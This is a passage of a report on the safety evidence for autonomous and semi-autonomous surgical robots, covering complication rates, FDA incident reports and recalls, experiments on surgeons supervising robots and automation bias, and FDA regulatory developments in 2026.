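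The TSolution One often stops because its software calculates that the knee is outside the cutter's reach. *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* explains that a member of the manufacturer's staff must be in the operating room to control the robot and correct such errors. Positioning the patient and robot carefully beforehand makes these errors less common. Stopping is safer than cutting in the wrong place, but the patient spends longer in surgery and has had a CT scan for nothing. The surgeon must also be able to finish the operation by hand, possibly on bone that the robot has partly milled.

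Nogalo and colleagues also found more accidental injuries with active robots. These included a torn tendon below the kneecap, a fractured kneecap and an injury to the peroneal nerve area of the leg. Their tables list seven injuries among 82 patients treated with active robots (8.5%) and one among 111 treated with a semi-active robot (0.9%).

These rates are probably too high, because the calculation includes only studies that reported at least one injury. The review covers about 1,470 patients treated with active robots. If the studies that listed no injuries really had none, the rate for active robots would fall from 8.5% to about 0.5%. By the same reasoning, the share of abandoned procedures would fall from 13% to about 2%. The true figures probably lie in between, since researchers who were studying operating times or costs may not have reported every injury.

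The largest randomised trial in the review compared 975 robotic knee replacements with 990 manual ones. The robotic operations took 97 minutes on average, compared with 69 minutes for the manual ones. Blood loss was only 6 millilitres greater with the robot, though the review lists this as a disadvantage.

Stulberg, Zadzilka and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and effective use of active robotics for TKA*, followed 115 US patients for at least six months after total knee replacement with the TSolution One robot. None had any of the robot-related complications that the researchers had listed in advance. In 11.2% of cases, however, the leg's alignment differed from the plan by more than 3 degrees.

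The trial's count of zero complications depends on which events were listed as complications. Nogalo and colleagues include another article on 115 TSolution One patients, apparently the same group, which reports a metal tack left in one patient's thigh bone as a definite complication of the device. Even with no complications in 115 patients, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, by the same 95% calculation used for the animal trials. The trial had no manual surgery group for comparison, and the manufacturer paid for it.

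### Cutting the prostate with a water jet

An enlarged prostate can block the flow of urine. In the standard operation, transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), a surgeon passes an instrument through the urethra and removes tissue with an electrically heated loop. The AquaBeam robot removes tissue with a high-pressure jet of salt water, in a treatment called Aquablation.

*Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* describes how the surgeon inserts the jet through the urethra and anchors it to an arm, then places an ultrasound probe in the rectum and uses its images to plan which tissue to remove. The robot then moves the jet back and forth and from side to side to cut away that tissue. Cutting takes only four or five minutes, according to *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia*, so the surgeon has little time to notice a mistake.

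Triantafyllou, Arseniou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 studies in *Complication Profile and Safety Outcomes of Aquablation in the Management of BPH*. The only randomised trial among them was WATER, a double-blind comparison of the Aquablation robot with TURP. Its main safety measure combined lasting minor problems with all more serious complications.

| Complications in the WATER trial | AquaBeam | TURP |
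|---|---|---|
| Main safety measure | 26% | 42% |
| Lasting minor problems, such as loss of ejaculation or incontinence | 7% | 25% |
| More serious complications (grade 2 or above) | 20% | 23% |
| Loss of ejaculation | 10% | 36% |

The overall advantage came mainly from fewer lasting minor problems. The difference in more serious complications was not statistically significant. WATER therefore gives good evidence that the robot better preserves sexual function, which matters to many patients, but not that it prevents dangerous complications. The *Evidence summary* from NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, reports that only about half of the men had data at five years, partly because of the pandemic.

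The main danger of Aquablation is bleeding. A heated loop seals blood vessels as it cuts, but a water jet does not. *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia* gives this as the main reason for bleeding after the procedure.

Bleeding was more common in WATER II, an uncontrolled study of 101 men with large prostates. Triantafyllou and colleagues count six transfusions around the time of surgery, while *Pharmacological and interventional treatment of benign prostatic obstruction* gives a total of ten. The higher figure probably includes men who bled later. *First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure* followed patients treated in ordinary practice, and 14 (7.9%) had to return to the operating room because of bleeding.

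The largest improvement in the robot's safety came from a step that surgeons perform by hand. After the jet has finished, they seal vessels at the neck of the bladder with heat to reduce bleeding. *Minimally invasive treatments for benign prostatic hyperplasia* cites a study of more than 2,000 men in which only 0.8% needed a transfusion once surgeons did this.

Comparisons with laser surgery give mixed results:

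- In *Aquablation versus HoLEP in patients with benign prostatic hyperplasia*, six of 16 men had a severe complication after the water jet, compared with one of 24 after laser surgery.
- In a larger study that Triantafyllou and colleagues describe, with 75 men in each group, transfusions were equally rare with both methods. Loss of blood was greater with the water jet, but only 6.6% of the men had problems with ejaculation, compared with 89.3% after laser surgery.

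Neither study was randomized. In the larger one, the men chose their own treatment, and those who wanted to preserve ejaculation had a reason to choose the robot. Surgeons' experience also varied between hospitals.

Rare complications can be severe. One man in the ordinary-practice study had a perforated rectum and needed a temporary colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste. One of the 16 men in the laser comparison also had a perforation. Another study in the review, of 174 men, reported one death (a grade 5 complication), though a death after surgery doesn't by itself show that the robot caused it.

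### The FDA's database of incident reports

The FDA keeps incident reports in a public database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers must report when their device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Importers and hospitals must also report certain incidents, and doctors, nurses and patients can report voluntarily.

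A report usually includes the name of the device, the type of event and a short written account. The FDA warns that these accounts often lack detail and that it sometimes receives several reports about one incident, according to a Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The agency removes trade secrets before publication and cautions that reports alone can't establish blame.

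Alemzadeh and colleagues analysed MAUDE reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 of deaths, 1,391 of injuries and 8,061 of malfunctions. In some cases, broken or burnt pieces of instruments fell into patients, or electricity arced from instruments to tissue. The analysis is now mainly of historical interest. Most of the reports concerned teleoperated da Vinci robots, so they show how surgical machinery can fail but not what happens when a robot moves autonomously.

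More recent analyses include robots with some autonomy. *Aquablation, prostatic urethral lift, and transurethral water vapor therapy* (Kaplan-Marans et al., 2021) examined reports from 2015 to 2020 on three prostate treatments. Of the 102 reports about Aquablation, the water-jet treatment, 79 described severe or life-threatening events. There were 32 transfusions and four perforated rectums. Motion errors were among the most common malfunctions, with eight reported.

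The 32 transfusions make up 31% of the water jet reports, but in the clinical studies that Triantafyllou and colleagues reviewed, between 1% and 8% of patients needed a transfusion. People mostly file reports when something has gone wrong, so serious events make up a much larger share of reports than of operations.

*The role of manufacturer and user facility database in evaluating BPH* examined 11 articles that used MAUDE to study prostate procedures. Nine calculated "incidence" by dividing by the number of reported events or malfunctions rather than the number of patients. The review concludes that MAUDE can reveal previously unknown complications but that researchers should not use it to calculate rates.

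The database has been useful for the water jet because four reported rectal perforations are enough to alert surgeons to the danger, even without a perforation rate.

*Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. Hardware failures during surgery accounted for 304 of the 546 events (56%). This share may be high partly because hardware failures are easy to recognise and the manufacturer may have to report them, while a slightly misplaced implant might not cause trouble for years.

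### Injuries reported after AI was added to a navigation system

The Reuters investigation also examined reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. The surgeon holds the instruments, and a screen shows where they are inside the patient's head. TruDi is not a robot, but an autonomous robot would need the same kind of information to steer itself.

TruDi had been on sale for about three years when the company Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. The software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon selects. Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Between late 2021 and November 2025, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured.

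Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about the location of their instruments. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from another patient's nose. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi.

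Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and any alleged injury. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the allegations in both lawsuits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Reuters could not independently verify the patients' claims.

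The role of AI is uncertain for other reasons too. The company's description of the new features mentions recognising anatomy and planning a path, but most of the injury reports concern the location of instruments. A registration or tracking error can make a navigation system show an instrument in the wrong place, whether or not the system uses machine learning. The update could also have affected registration or tracking, but the public reports don't show whether it did. The two stroke cases involved the same surgeon, so they can't show whether other surgeons had similar problems with the software.

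### How the same reports fit different injury rates

The number of TruDi reports rose from about three a year to about 25. To tell whether surgery with TruDi became more dangerous, researchers would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with it before and after the change. The operation counts in this table are invented.

| Period | Reports | Operations (invented) | Reports per 1,000 operations |
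|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 4,000 | 2 |
| After AI, if use grew slowly | 100 | 10,000 | 10 |
| After AI, if use grew quickly | 100 | 100,000 | 1 |

With the same 100 reports, the rate of reports could have risen fivefold if use grew slowly, or fallen by half if use grew quickly.

Even with accurate operation counts, the result would be the rate of reports, which may differ from the rate of injuries. Suppose surgeons performed 100,000 operations and people filed 100 injury reports. The injury rate would be 0.1% if people reported every injury once, 1% if they reported only one in ten injuries, once each, and 0.05% if they reported every injury twice.

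The share of injuries that people report can also change over time. A surgeon who hears about a lawsuit may report a problem that they would not have reported before, and a manufacturer may examine complaints more carefully after an inspection. Reports about a new feature might therefore increase even if injuries do not. Comparing two robots has the same problem, because one manufacturer may follow up complaints more thoroughly than another.

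Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated the number of robotic operations and used it to calculate a rate of roughly 80 reports of injury or death per 100,000 procedures. This rate is more informative than a count of reports, but it doesn't correct for unreported injuries.

### Recalls

In a recall, a manufacturer corrects or removes a product that is faulty or does not meet regulations. The correction can be as small as a software update or a new warning in the manual, so a recalled robot may stay in the operating room.

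The Reuters investigation cites a study by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 FDA-authorised devices with AI to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The study covered medical AI in general, much of which analyses images and does not move instruments. Early recalls could mean that companies released products too soon, or that they found and fixed software faults quickly.

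A count of recalls doesn't measure harm, because one recall may involve thousands of machines with a minor fault and another a few machines with a dangerous one. As with incident reports, researchers would need to know how often surgeons used the machines and what happened to the patients.

### Finding out which function caused an injury

Surgeons and robots share the work, so even a reliable injury rate for a robot would not show how often its autonomy causes injuries. For example, MAUDE lists the rectal perforations under the AquaBeam, which cuts by itself, but UroToday's commentary on Kaplan-Marans and colleagues' analysis attributes them to the ultrasound probe, which the surgeon inserts. Counting them as autonomous cutting errors would be a mistake, though the procedure as a whole would still be responsible, since the robot can't work without the ultrasound images.

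Incident reports rarely contain enough detail to identify the cause of a problem. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of products with AI. At least 115 (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. Software may also have failed in some of the other cases, because a surgeon may not know whether a wrong position on the screen came from a learned model, a loose marker or an outdated scan.

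Classifying events by malfunction doesn't solve the problem either. Heidenberg, Nethery and colleagues (2024), in *Are adverse events during surgery for benign prostatic hyperplasia device related?*, analysed 873 MAUDE events from prostate procedures. Water-jet procedures had a higher proportion of clinically significant complications than other procedures. They found no association between such complications and a reported malfunction, and concluded that malfunctions did not drive the complications.

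A finding that the device did not malfunction does not rule out harm by the robot. If a surgeon draws the cutting map slightly too wide and the robot follows it exactly, the robot harms the patient without malfunctioning. The same is true if a bone mill cuts an accurate cavity but a nearby tendon tears. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA cover this kind of harm, but a form that records whether the device malfunctioned can miss it.

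To isolate the effect of autonomy, investigators would need to know which function was active when the injury happened, what the sensors measured and whether the surgeon had stepped in. They would also need the same information from operations without injuries. For example, finding that half of the injuries with a bone mill happened during automatic cutting would be worrying if automatic cutting took up 5% of the operation, but less so if it took up 80%. They would still have to allow for cutting being riskier than preparation, whether the robot or the surgeon does it. A randomised trial like Honl and colleagues' avoids some of these difficulties by comparing whole operations with and without the robot, but it would need thousands of patients to detect a difference in the rate of a rare injury.

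## Experiments on surgeons supervising a robot

Most proposals for autonomous surgery rely on a surgeon to watch the robot and step in when it goes wrong. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) argues that more autonomy doesn't mean less human oversight, because people still choose the robot's task and path, set up the machine and position the patient. Whether a person can catch the robot's mistakes in time is a separate question, which experiments can test without putting patients at risk.

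### How much time a supervisor has

To prevent an injury, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, judge whether it is dangerous and stop the tool. A tool moving at 10 mm per second travels another 10 mm if this takes one second. If an artery lies 2 mm beyond the planned cut, the supervisor has 0.2 seconds to stop the tool once it passes the end of the cut.

One second is a realistic, possibly optimistic, estimate of a supervisor's reaction time. In a simulated operation on the bone behind the ear, 14 medical students and recent graduates had to press a pedal whenever they heard a sound. They took about 0.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 1.1 seconds while drilling. A supervisor whose hands are free might react faster than someone who is drilling, but a blade drifting off course is harder to recognise than a sound.

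People can also fall behind when they watch a task instead of doing it. In an eye-tracking experiment on a manual task related to keyhole surgery, people's eyes began to move about 0.6 seconds later when they watched the task than when they did it themselves. A tool moving at 10 mm per second travels 6 mm in that time.

The highest speed at which a supervisor can still stop the tool in time is the margin divided by the total time to stop, which includes any video delay and the robot's braking time.

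| Total time to stop | Highest speed with a 2 mm margin | Highest speed with a 6 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 4 mm per second | 12 mm per second |
| 1 second | 2 mm per second | 6 mm per second |
| 2 seconds | 1 mm per second | 3 mm per second |

Slowing down adds little time to a short cut. A 20 mm cut takes 10 seconds at 2 mm per second, compared with 2 seconds at 10 mm per second. But the calculation holds only if the supervisor can see the error as soon as it begins. If the artery is hidden under fat, the first visible sign may be blood. The robot then has to get the supervisor's approval before it cuts or detect the error itself, for example with an automatic monitor.

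Taking over the operation takes longer than stopping it, because the surgeon first has to work out what the robot was doing. The best measurements of takeover time come from driving. *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020), which describes an experiment using a da Vinci console to control a simulated car, gives a typical range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers to take over when the situation isn't critical.

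A surgeon's first movements after taking over from a robot may also be poor. Stanford Bio-X describes a test-track study in which 22 drivers took back control of a car. They needed time to adjust if conditions such as speed had changed since they last steered. By analogy, a surgeon might have similar trouble if the robot had stretched the tissue in the meantime, but the study did not test this.

### Checking the robot's information before it moves

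Few published experiments have had people supervise an automated surgical task that goes wrong. The two that come closest, both from Johns Hopkins University, tested whether people could spot a bad registration before a robot acted on it. They did not measure how fast people could stop a moving tool.

In *Feeling the Stakes*, Cho, Wu and colleagues showed university volunteers X-rays of a vertebra with the software's alignment drawn on top, and asked them to accept or reject each alignment. Half did this in an office. The other half sat in a mock operating room, where a robot arm moved as if to insert a needle into a phantom each time they accepted one.

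The analysis covered 18 people, nine in the mock operating room and nine in the office, who each judged six cases in the main task. They were right 73% of the time in the operating room and 70% in the office, compared with 50% expected from guessing. People near the robot felt that their decisions mattered more, clicked about twice as often and reported a larger rise in workload, but they were not significantly more accurate. The experiment may have been too small to detect a moderate improvement. Both groups were wrong more than a quarter of the time, even though they did not have to respond in time to stop a moving blade.

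Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, tested whether a second opinion from AI would help people judge how well images were aligned. They trained software to judge whether an alignment of the pelvis was accurate to within 2 mm. Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 cases in each condition.

| Who judged the alignment | Accuracy |
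|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People who saw the AI's verdict | 71% |
| People who saw the verdict and an explanation | 68% |
| AI alone | 76% |

The human scores are weighted to reflect how often the AI was right and wrong on the full set of test images. About 72% of the alignments in that set were bad, so a person who rejected every one would have scored 72%, more than people scored with or without help. Rejecting everything would be useless in practice because the robot would never start, but the comparison makes the accuracy scores look less impressive. Relying on the AI's approval was also risky, since about 45% of the alignments it approved were bad.

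Participants often did well when the AI was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. A revised summary of the work, *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), also reports that the AI alone was the most accurate, and adds that people had a significantly lower workload with its help.

In the animal trials of the suturing robot STAR, researchers counted how often an operator corrected it. The robot waited for approval before each stitch, so those counts don't measure how operators react to a sudden error.

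### Automation bias

Trouble overruling a machine is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system even when other information contradicts it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has given no warning. For example, a surgeon makes an error of commission by approving a bad registration because the screen marks it as good, and an error of omission by waiting for an alarm after seeing the blade drift.

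Some evidence comes from surgeons, but it concerns written advice rather than robots. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes an experiment in which surgeons rated how language models handled 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw expert answers and could change their ratings. They changed 7.6% of ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6% the other way, so their first ratings had more often been too generous than too harsh.

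The clearest measurements come from other kinds of clinical automation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

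Other studies found smaller effects. *Black Box Warning* cites one in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites another in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. These percentages don't all measure the same thing, and none can serve as an estimate for surgery. But they make it unsafe to assume that the surgeon's judgement is independent of the robot's, as the simplest fault tree does. A robot with a long record of success might make its supervisor less likely to question a rare mistake.

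### Losing track of the operation

Situational awareness consists of perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In gallbladder surgery, a supervisor would need to see both ducts, know which one the robot has clipped and anticipate where the blades will close. Researchers worry that people lose this awareness when they stop doing the work themselves.

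The researchers tested this in the simulated ear operation with a system that tracked the drill and stopped it automatically at the edge of a safe region. Each participant operated once with the system and once without. The researchers interrupted them partway through to ask questions about the operation.

Participants correctly answered an average of 1.0 out of 3 anatomy questions with the system, compared with 1.6 without it. They judged the drill's distance from delicate structures equally well, and their recall of completed steps and estimates of the time remaining did not differ significantly. Only one of the four measures therefore suggested a loss of awareness, and the participants were a small group of beginners. They injured no delicate structures with the system, but damaged a large vein in three of the 14 operations without it.

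Röttger, Schulze-Kissing and Manzey surveyed 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals about navigation systems, where the surgeon still moves the instruments. The surgeons said the systems improved their situational awareness. This is their opinion, but it is plausible that a display gives surgeons more information while an automatic function gives them less reason to pay attention.

### Losing manual skill

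A surgeon who supervises most operations gets less practice at performing them but still has to take over when the robot fails, which may happen in the most difficult cases. In the ROBODOC hip trial, surgeons had to finish 13 of 74 operations by hand.

Most of the evidence for a loss of skill in surgery is opinion. Surgeons in Röttger and colleagues' survey saw it as a possible risk only for inexperienced surgeons. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, patients feared that surgeons who relied on robots might be unable to take over after a malfunction.

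In one experiment, twenty-one medical students practised the ear operation five times, about half of them with the automatic drill stop, and then all operated without it. Neither group injured a delicate structure in the final test, and the drill stop had no significant effect on how much the students had learned. This suggests that the drill stop does not hinder learning over a few sessions, but it is little evidence about surgeons who might supervise a robot for ten years. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether trainees still perform well after the guidance is removed, and the same test is the relevant one for these surgeons.

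### When automation frees attention

There is also evidence that automation makes a surgeon's work easier. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, a robot cleared blood while a person controlled the main instruments. People finished faster and found the task less mentally demanding than when they also had to control the suction. *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* (2024) reports that automatic positioning of the tool reduced workload by about 27% and time by about 13%, but it tested only four people, none with surgical training.

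Colan and colleagues describe a simulated task in which human-AI teams had fewer collisions when the human controlled the grippers and the AI controlled the cutting tool. People rated the cutting tool as twice as demanding to control, so this gave the AI the harder job.

Some experiments found that robotic assistance increased workload. In *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, expert eye surgeons positioned their instruments more accurately with shared autonomy, but some felt a higher workload with the robotic setups, possibly because they weren't used to the controls. The automatic drill stop raised reported workload from 9.3 to 13.5 on a 20-point scale and lengthened the operation from 64 to 100 minutes, although participants' heart rates rose less. The drill often stopped for technical reasons, such as a blocked tracking camera,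 and each time the participant had to look up and find out why. Seven experienced surgeons who later tried the system also took longer and reported more workload, although their results improved.

None of the 19 console studies that Colan and colleagues summarise reports how well surgeons noticed a robot's mistakes, and a lower workload doesn't show that a surgeon is supervising well. If a suction robot lets the surgeon concentrate on stitching, the surgeon is probably paying less attention to the suction. That may be worthwhile when the robot's likely errors are minor, but it wouldn't be for a robot that cuts beside an artery.

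*Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) supports matching the level of supervision to the task. In its two surgical experiments, simple cuts went best with little supervision, while complex tasks went better but took longer when the person was more involved.

### Asking first

A robot that asks for confirmation before an irreversible step removes the time pressure on the surgeon. The surgeon can study the duct for ten seconds before the blades close, instead of reacting after they start to move.

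However, confirmation depends on the surgeon's judgement, and the Johns Hopkins experiments give reason for caution about relying on it. Confirmation also can't catch an error that arises afterwards, such as tissue slipping as the blades close. If the robot asks too often, surgeons could start approving out of habit, so it should ask only before steps it can't undo.

### Showing uncertainty and the intended path

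A display of the robot's uncertainty could tell the surgeon when to look more closely. Cho, Do and colleagues included such a display in their software's explanations. The software showed a single answer when it was confident and both "accept" and "reject" when it wasn't, along with a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. People trusted this version more, but their overall accuracy fell from 71% to 68%. With only five participants, that drop could easily be chance.

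Uncertainty estimates may be more useful when they change what the robot does. Cho, Zou and colleagues describe a version of STAR that adjusted its level of automation to its confidence, which reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control. They also describe a method that maps where in the surgical field a registration is reliable, so a surgeon could rely on it in some places and check it in others. Neither approach helps when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong result.

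Showing the surgeon the robot's planned path lets them object before the tool moves. One system in the same review overlays the path of a spinal screw on the surgeon's view and allows changes during the operation. Another, for drilling screw holes, combined such an overlay with force feedback and a model of where the surgeon was looking. It outperformed a human alone and a robot alone, which is rare direct evidence for sharing control. An overlay is unreliable, however, if its registration to the patient's anatomy is inaccurate.

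### Pausing safely

Freezing in the middle of a cut or a bleed can itself cause harm, so the robot needs a different way of pausing in each situation. The examples below are illustrative.

| What the robot is doing | Danger of simply freezing | Safer pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting an organ that moves with breathing | The tissue pushes itself onto the blade | Switch off the cutting power and back away along the path already cut |
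| Holding a bleeding vessel closed | Little at first, but the vessel bleeds again if the grip loosens | Keep the grip force steady until the surgeon has control |
| Stretching tissue | A steady pull can tear it | Ease the tension slowly without letting go |
| Suctioning blood from an active bleed | Blood covers the camera's view | Continue the suction and stop only the cutting tools |

Each of these pauses requires the robot to identify what it is holding or cutting, which it may be unable to do if a sensing error caused the emergency. The surgeon therefore needs separate commands, such as "stop cutting", "hold" and "release", and enough practice to pick the right one quickly.

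The pause must also remain safe throughout the takeover. The researchers who tested the automatic drill stop suggested that a warning or a gradual slowing would disrupt the surgeon less than a complete stop. Slowing early would also give the surgeon time to understand what was wrong before taking the controls. A warning alone, however, would not solve the 0.2-second problem if the drill were already 2 mm from a nerve and still moving at full speed.

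## What regulators, standards bodies and expert panels say

Before anyone knows how often a surgical robot will injure patients, regulators have to decide whether it can be sold. Their statements, like those of standards committees and expert panels, show what informed people worry about and what evidence they want, but they are judgements and don't measure the risk.

In the second half of 2026, the FDA addressed autonomy in a talk by one of its officials, a discussion paper on generative AI, draft guidance on surgical robots, and a public workshop.

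### The FDA's list of risks

Agler, deputy director of the FDA office that covers surgical devices, gave the talk in August at a military health meeting. The risks and types of test in the table are Agler's, but the talk lists them separately. The surgical examples and the matching of tests to risks are illustrative.

| Risk | Example in surgery | Test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine carries out an error before the user can interrupt | The blades close on the wrong duct | Bench tests of stopping time |
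| It fails to adapt to unusual anatomy or changing conditions | The patient has an extra bile duct | Validation of the software on rare anatomy |
| Automation bias | The surgeon approves a wrong plan because the robot is usually right | Human factors tests with deliberate errors |
| Loss of situational awareness | The surgeon takes over without knowing which vessel the robot has clipped | Human factors tests with sudden handovers |
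| Users reject the automation | The surgeon switches off a function that works | Human factors tests and clinical studies |
| Direct harm to the patient | Uncontrolled bleeding | Animal and clinical studies |

Agler does not estimate how often any of these things happen. Agler describes automation bias as well documented across healthcare AI. The experiments on radiologists are consistent with this, but there is much less evidence about surgeons supervising robots.

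The talk also lists possible benefits, including more consistent results, less fatigue and access to specialist skills in places without specialists.

Agler presents the tests as possible ways to mitigate risk, but they only identify problems. If surgeons approve wrong plans in a trial, the manufacturer still has to change the design, perhaps by making the robot display both ducts before it cuts, and then repeat the trial.

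### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, from I (low) to III (high). The class largely determines what a manufacturer has to prove.

| Route | Typical use | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Moderate-risk device with a similar one already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, called the predicate |
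| De Novo | Moderate-risk device with no predicate | General rules and special controls can keep the risk acceptable |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High-risk device | The device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical evidence |

The 510(k) route works best when a new robot does much the same thing as an old one. Medtronic (2026) announced in November that the FDA had cleared its Hugo robot through a 510(k) for gallbladder removal, hernia repair and other general surgery, in addition to urology. A surgeon controls Hugo from a console, so other console robots are an obvious comparison.

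Comparison with a teleoperated robot is much less informative for a robot that chooses where to cut. Under US law, a device with different technology can still be substantially equivalent, but only if the difference doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The FDA can ask whether a teleoperated robot's scissors follow the surgeon's hand, but for an autonomous robot it also has to ask whether the software can distinguish the cystic duct from the common bile duct. The teleoperated robot's record provides no evidence on this, because the surgeon always made the distinction.

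A manufacturer could choose a predicate device with some autonomy, but the existing ones do quite different things. The TSolution One only mills bone, and the Maestro only moves a camera.

A series of small changes, each cleared separately, could also add up to a large one. For example, a company might get clearance for a robot that moves the camera, then for one that also holds tissue aside, then for one that also places clips. Each robot may resemble the one before it, even though the last has little in common with the first. The rule about different questions should prevent this, but only if reviewers recognise the step at which the robot starts to make decisions that could seriously injure a patient.

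Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's class, so the manufacturer of a class II device may need premarket approval for the new version. The manufacturer could then have to run a clinical trial rather than compare the device with an older one. Agler therefore advises companies to contact the FDA early. They can send questions before applying and normally get written answers within about 70 days.

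The De Novo route lies between the two. If the FDA accepts a new type of device this way, it sets special controls for that type, such as tests or warnings, and later devices can use the first one as a predicate. So if the special controls for the first tissue-cutting robot left out tests on bleeding tissue, later robots might also reach the market without them.

The FDA has guidance on one form of autonomy, physiologic closed-loop control, in which a machine such as an automated ventilator adjusts treatment in response to measurements from the patient's body. Agler suggests that such guidance may apply to some autonomous devices. It would help only partly with surgery, because a surgical robot has to interpret an image of anatomy that its own movements keep changing, while a ventilator works from a few measured quantities, such as the oxygen level in the blood.

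### Draft guidance for robots that surgeons control

The FDA has long treated surgical robots as tools that surgeons control. A paper for its 2015 workshop, published by FDAnews (2015), stated that the devices then in use were not really robots, because a robot has some autonomy, but that fully autonomous surgical technology might come eventually. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for patients and doctors, still describes robotically assisted devices as technology that lets the surgeon control and move instruments.

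The draft guidance takes the same approach. FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of updates from the agency's device centre, lists it under 24 September. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page draft covers what manufacturers should submit on topics including stability, delay, control of the instruments' position, software, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data and training.

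The FDA's recommendations on robotic surgical systems do not cover autonomous robots or robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by Medmarc, which insures device makers. The FDA adds that some of the recommendations may still be relevant to both.

Teleoperated robots are a sensible place to start because surgeons use them so much. MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices* reports more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. Much of the advice should also apply to autonomous robots, which need sterile instruments and protection from hackers just as much. A delay between the camera image and the movement is also just as dangerous in an autonomous robot.

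Other questions arise only when software determines the robot's movements, so guidance for surgeon-controlled robots does not need to cover them. A manufacturer would need to know how reliably its robot must tell two ducts apart, which steps require the surgeon's approval and how the robot should pause while holding a bleeding vessel.

The boundary between the two kinds of robot isn't clear either. Medmarc describes the draft as covering teleoperated systems under the direct control *or supervision* of a qualified practitioner. A surgeon supervises the TSolution One while it cuts but doesn't teleoperate it, so a manufacturer of a similar machine might not know whether the draft covers it.

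*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that surgical robots are among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

### The December workshop

The FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. On the event page, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), the agency invited manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and the public to share their experiences and views. The stated aim was to deepen the agency's understanding and support the evaluation of benefits and risks, not to announce rules.

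According to Medmarc, the workshop was due to discuss terminology, key technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and future policy for devices still in development. Terminology matters because a rule for "level 3" robots would be hard to apply while sources still grade similar robots differently. No account of the workshop's conclusions appears to have come out by 5 December.

The main dangers in remote surgery, where a surgeon makes the decisions, are delayed images and a lost connection, whereas the main danger in autonomous surgery is that the robot makes a bad decision. A remotely operated robot still needs at least a little autonomy to fail safely. If the connection drops while the surgeon is using the robot to hold a bleeding vessel closed, it has to keep its grip steady until someone at the bedside takes over.

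According to a notice on the same page, federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order. The new name doesn't imply that a device is more capable. Both terms may appear on FDA pages during the change, so a search may need to include both.

Medmarc reports that another US government agency, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, will provide up to $175.3 million over five years for work that includes autonomous robots to treat strokes from inside blood vessels. Developers of these robots may need answers from the FDA well before the five years are over.

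### Grading devices by autonomy and harm

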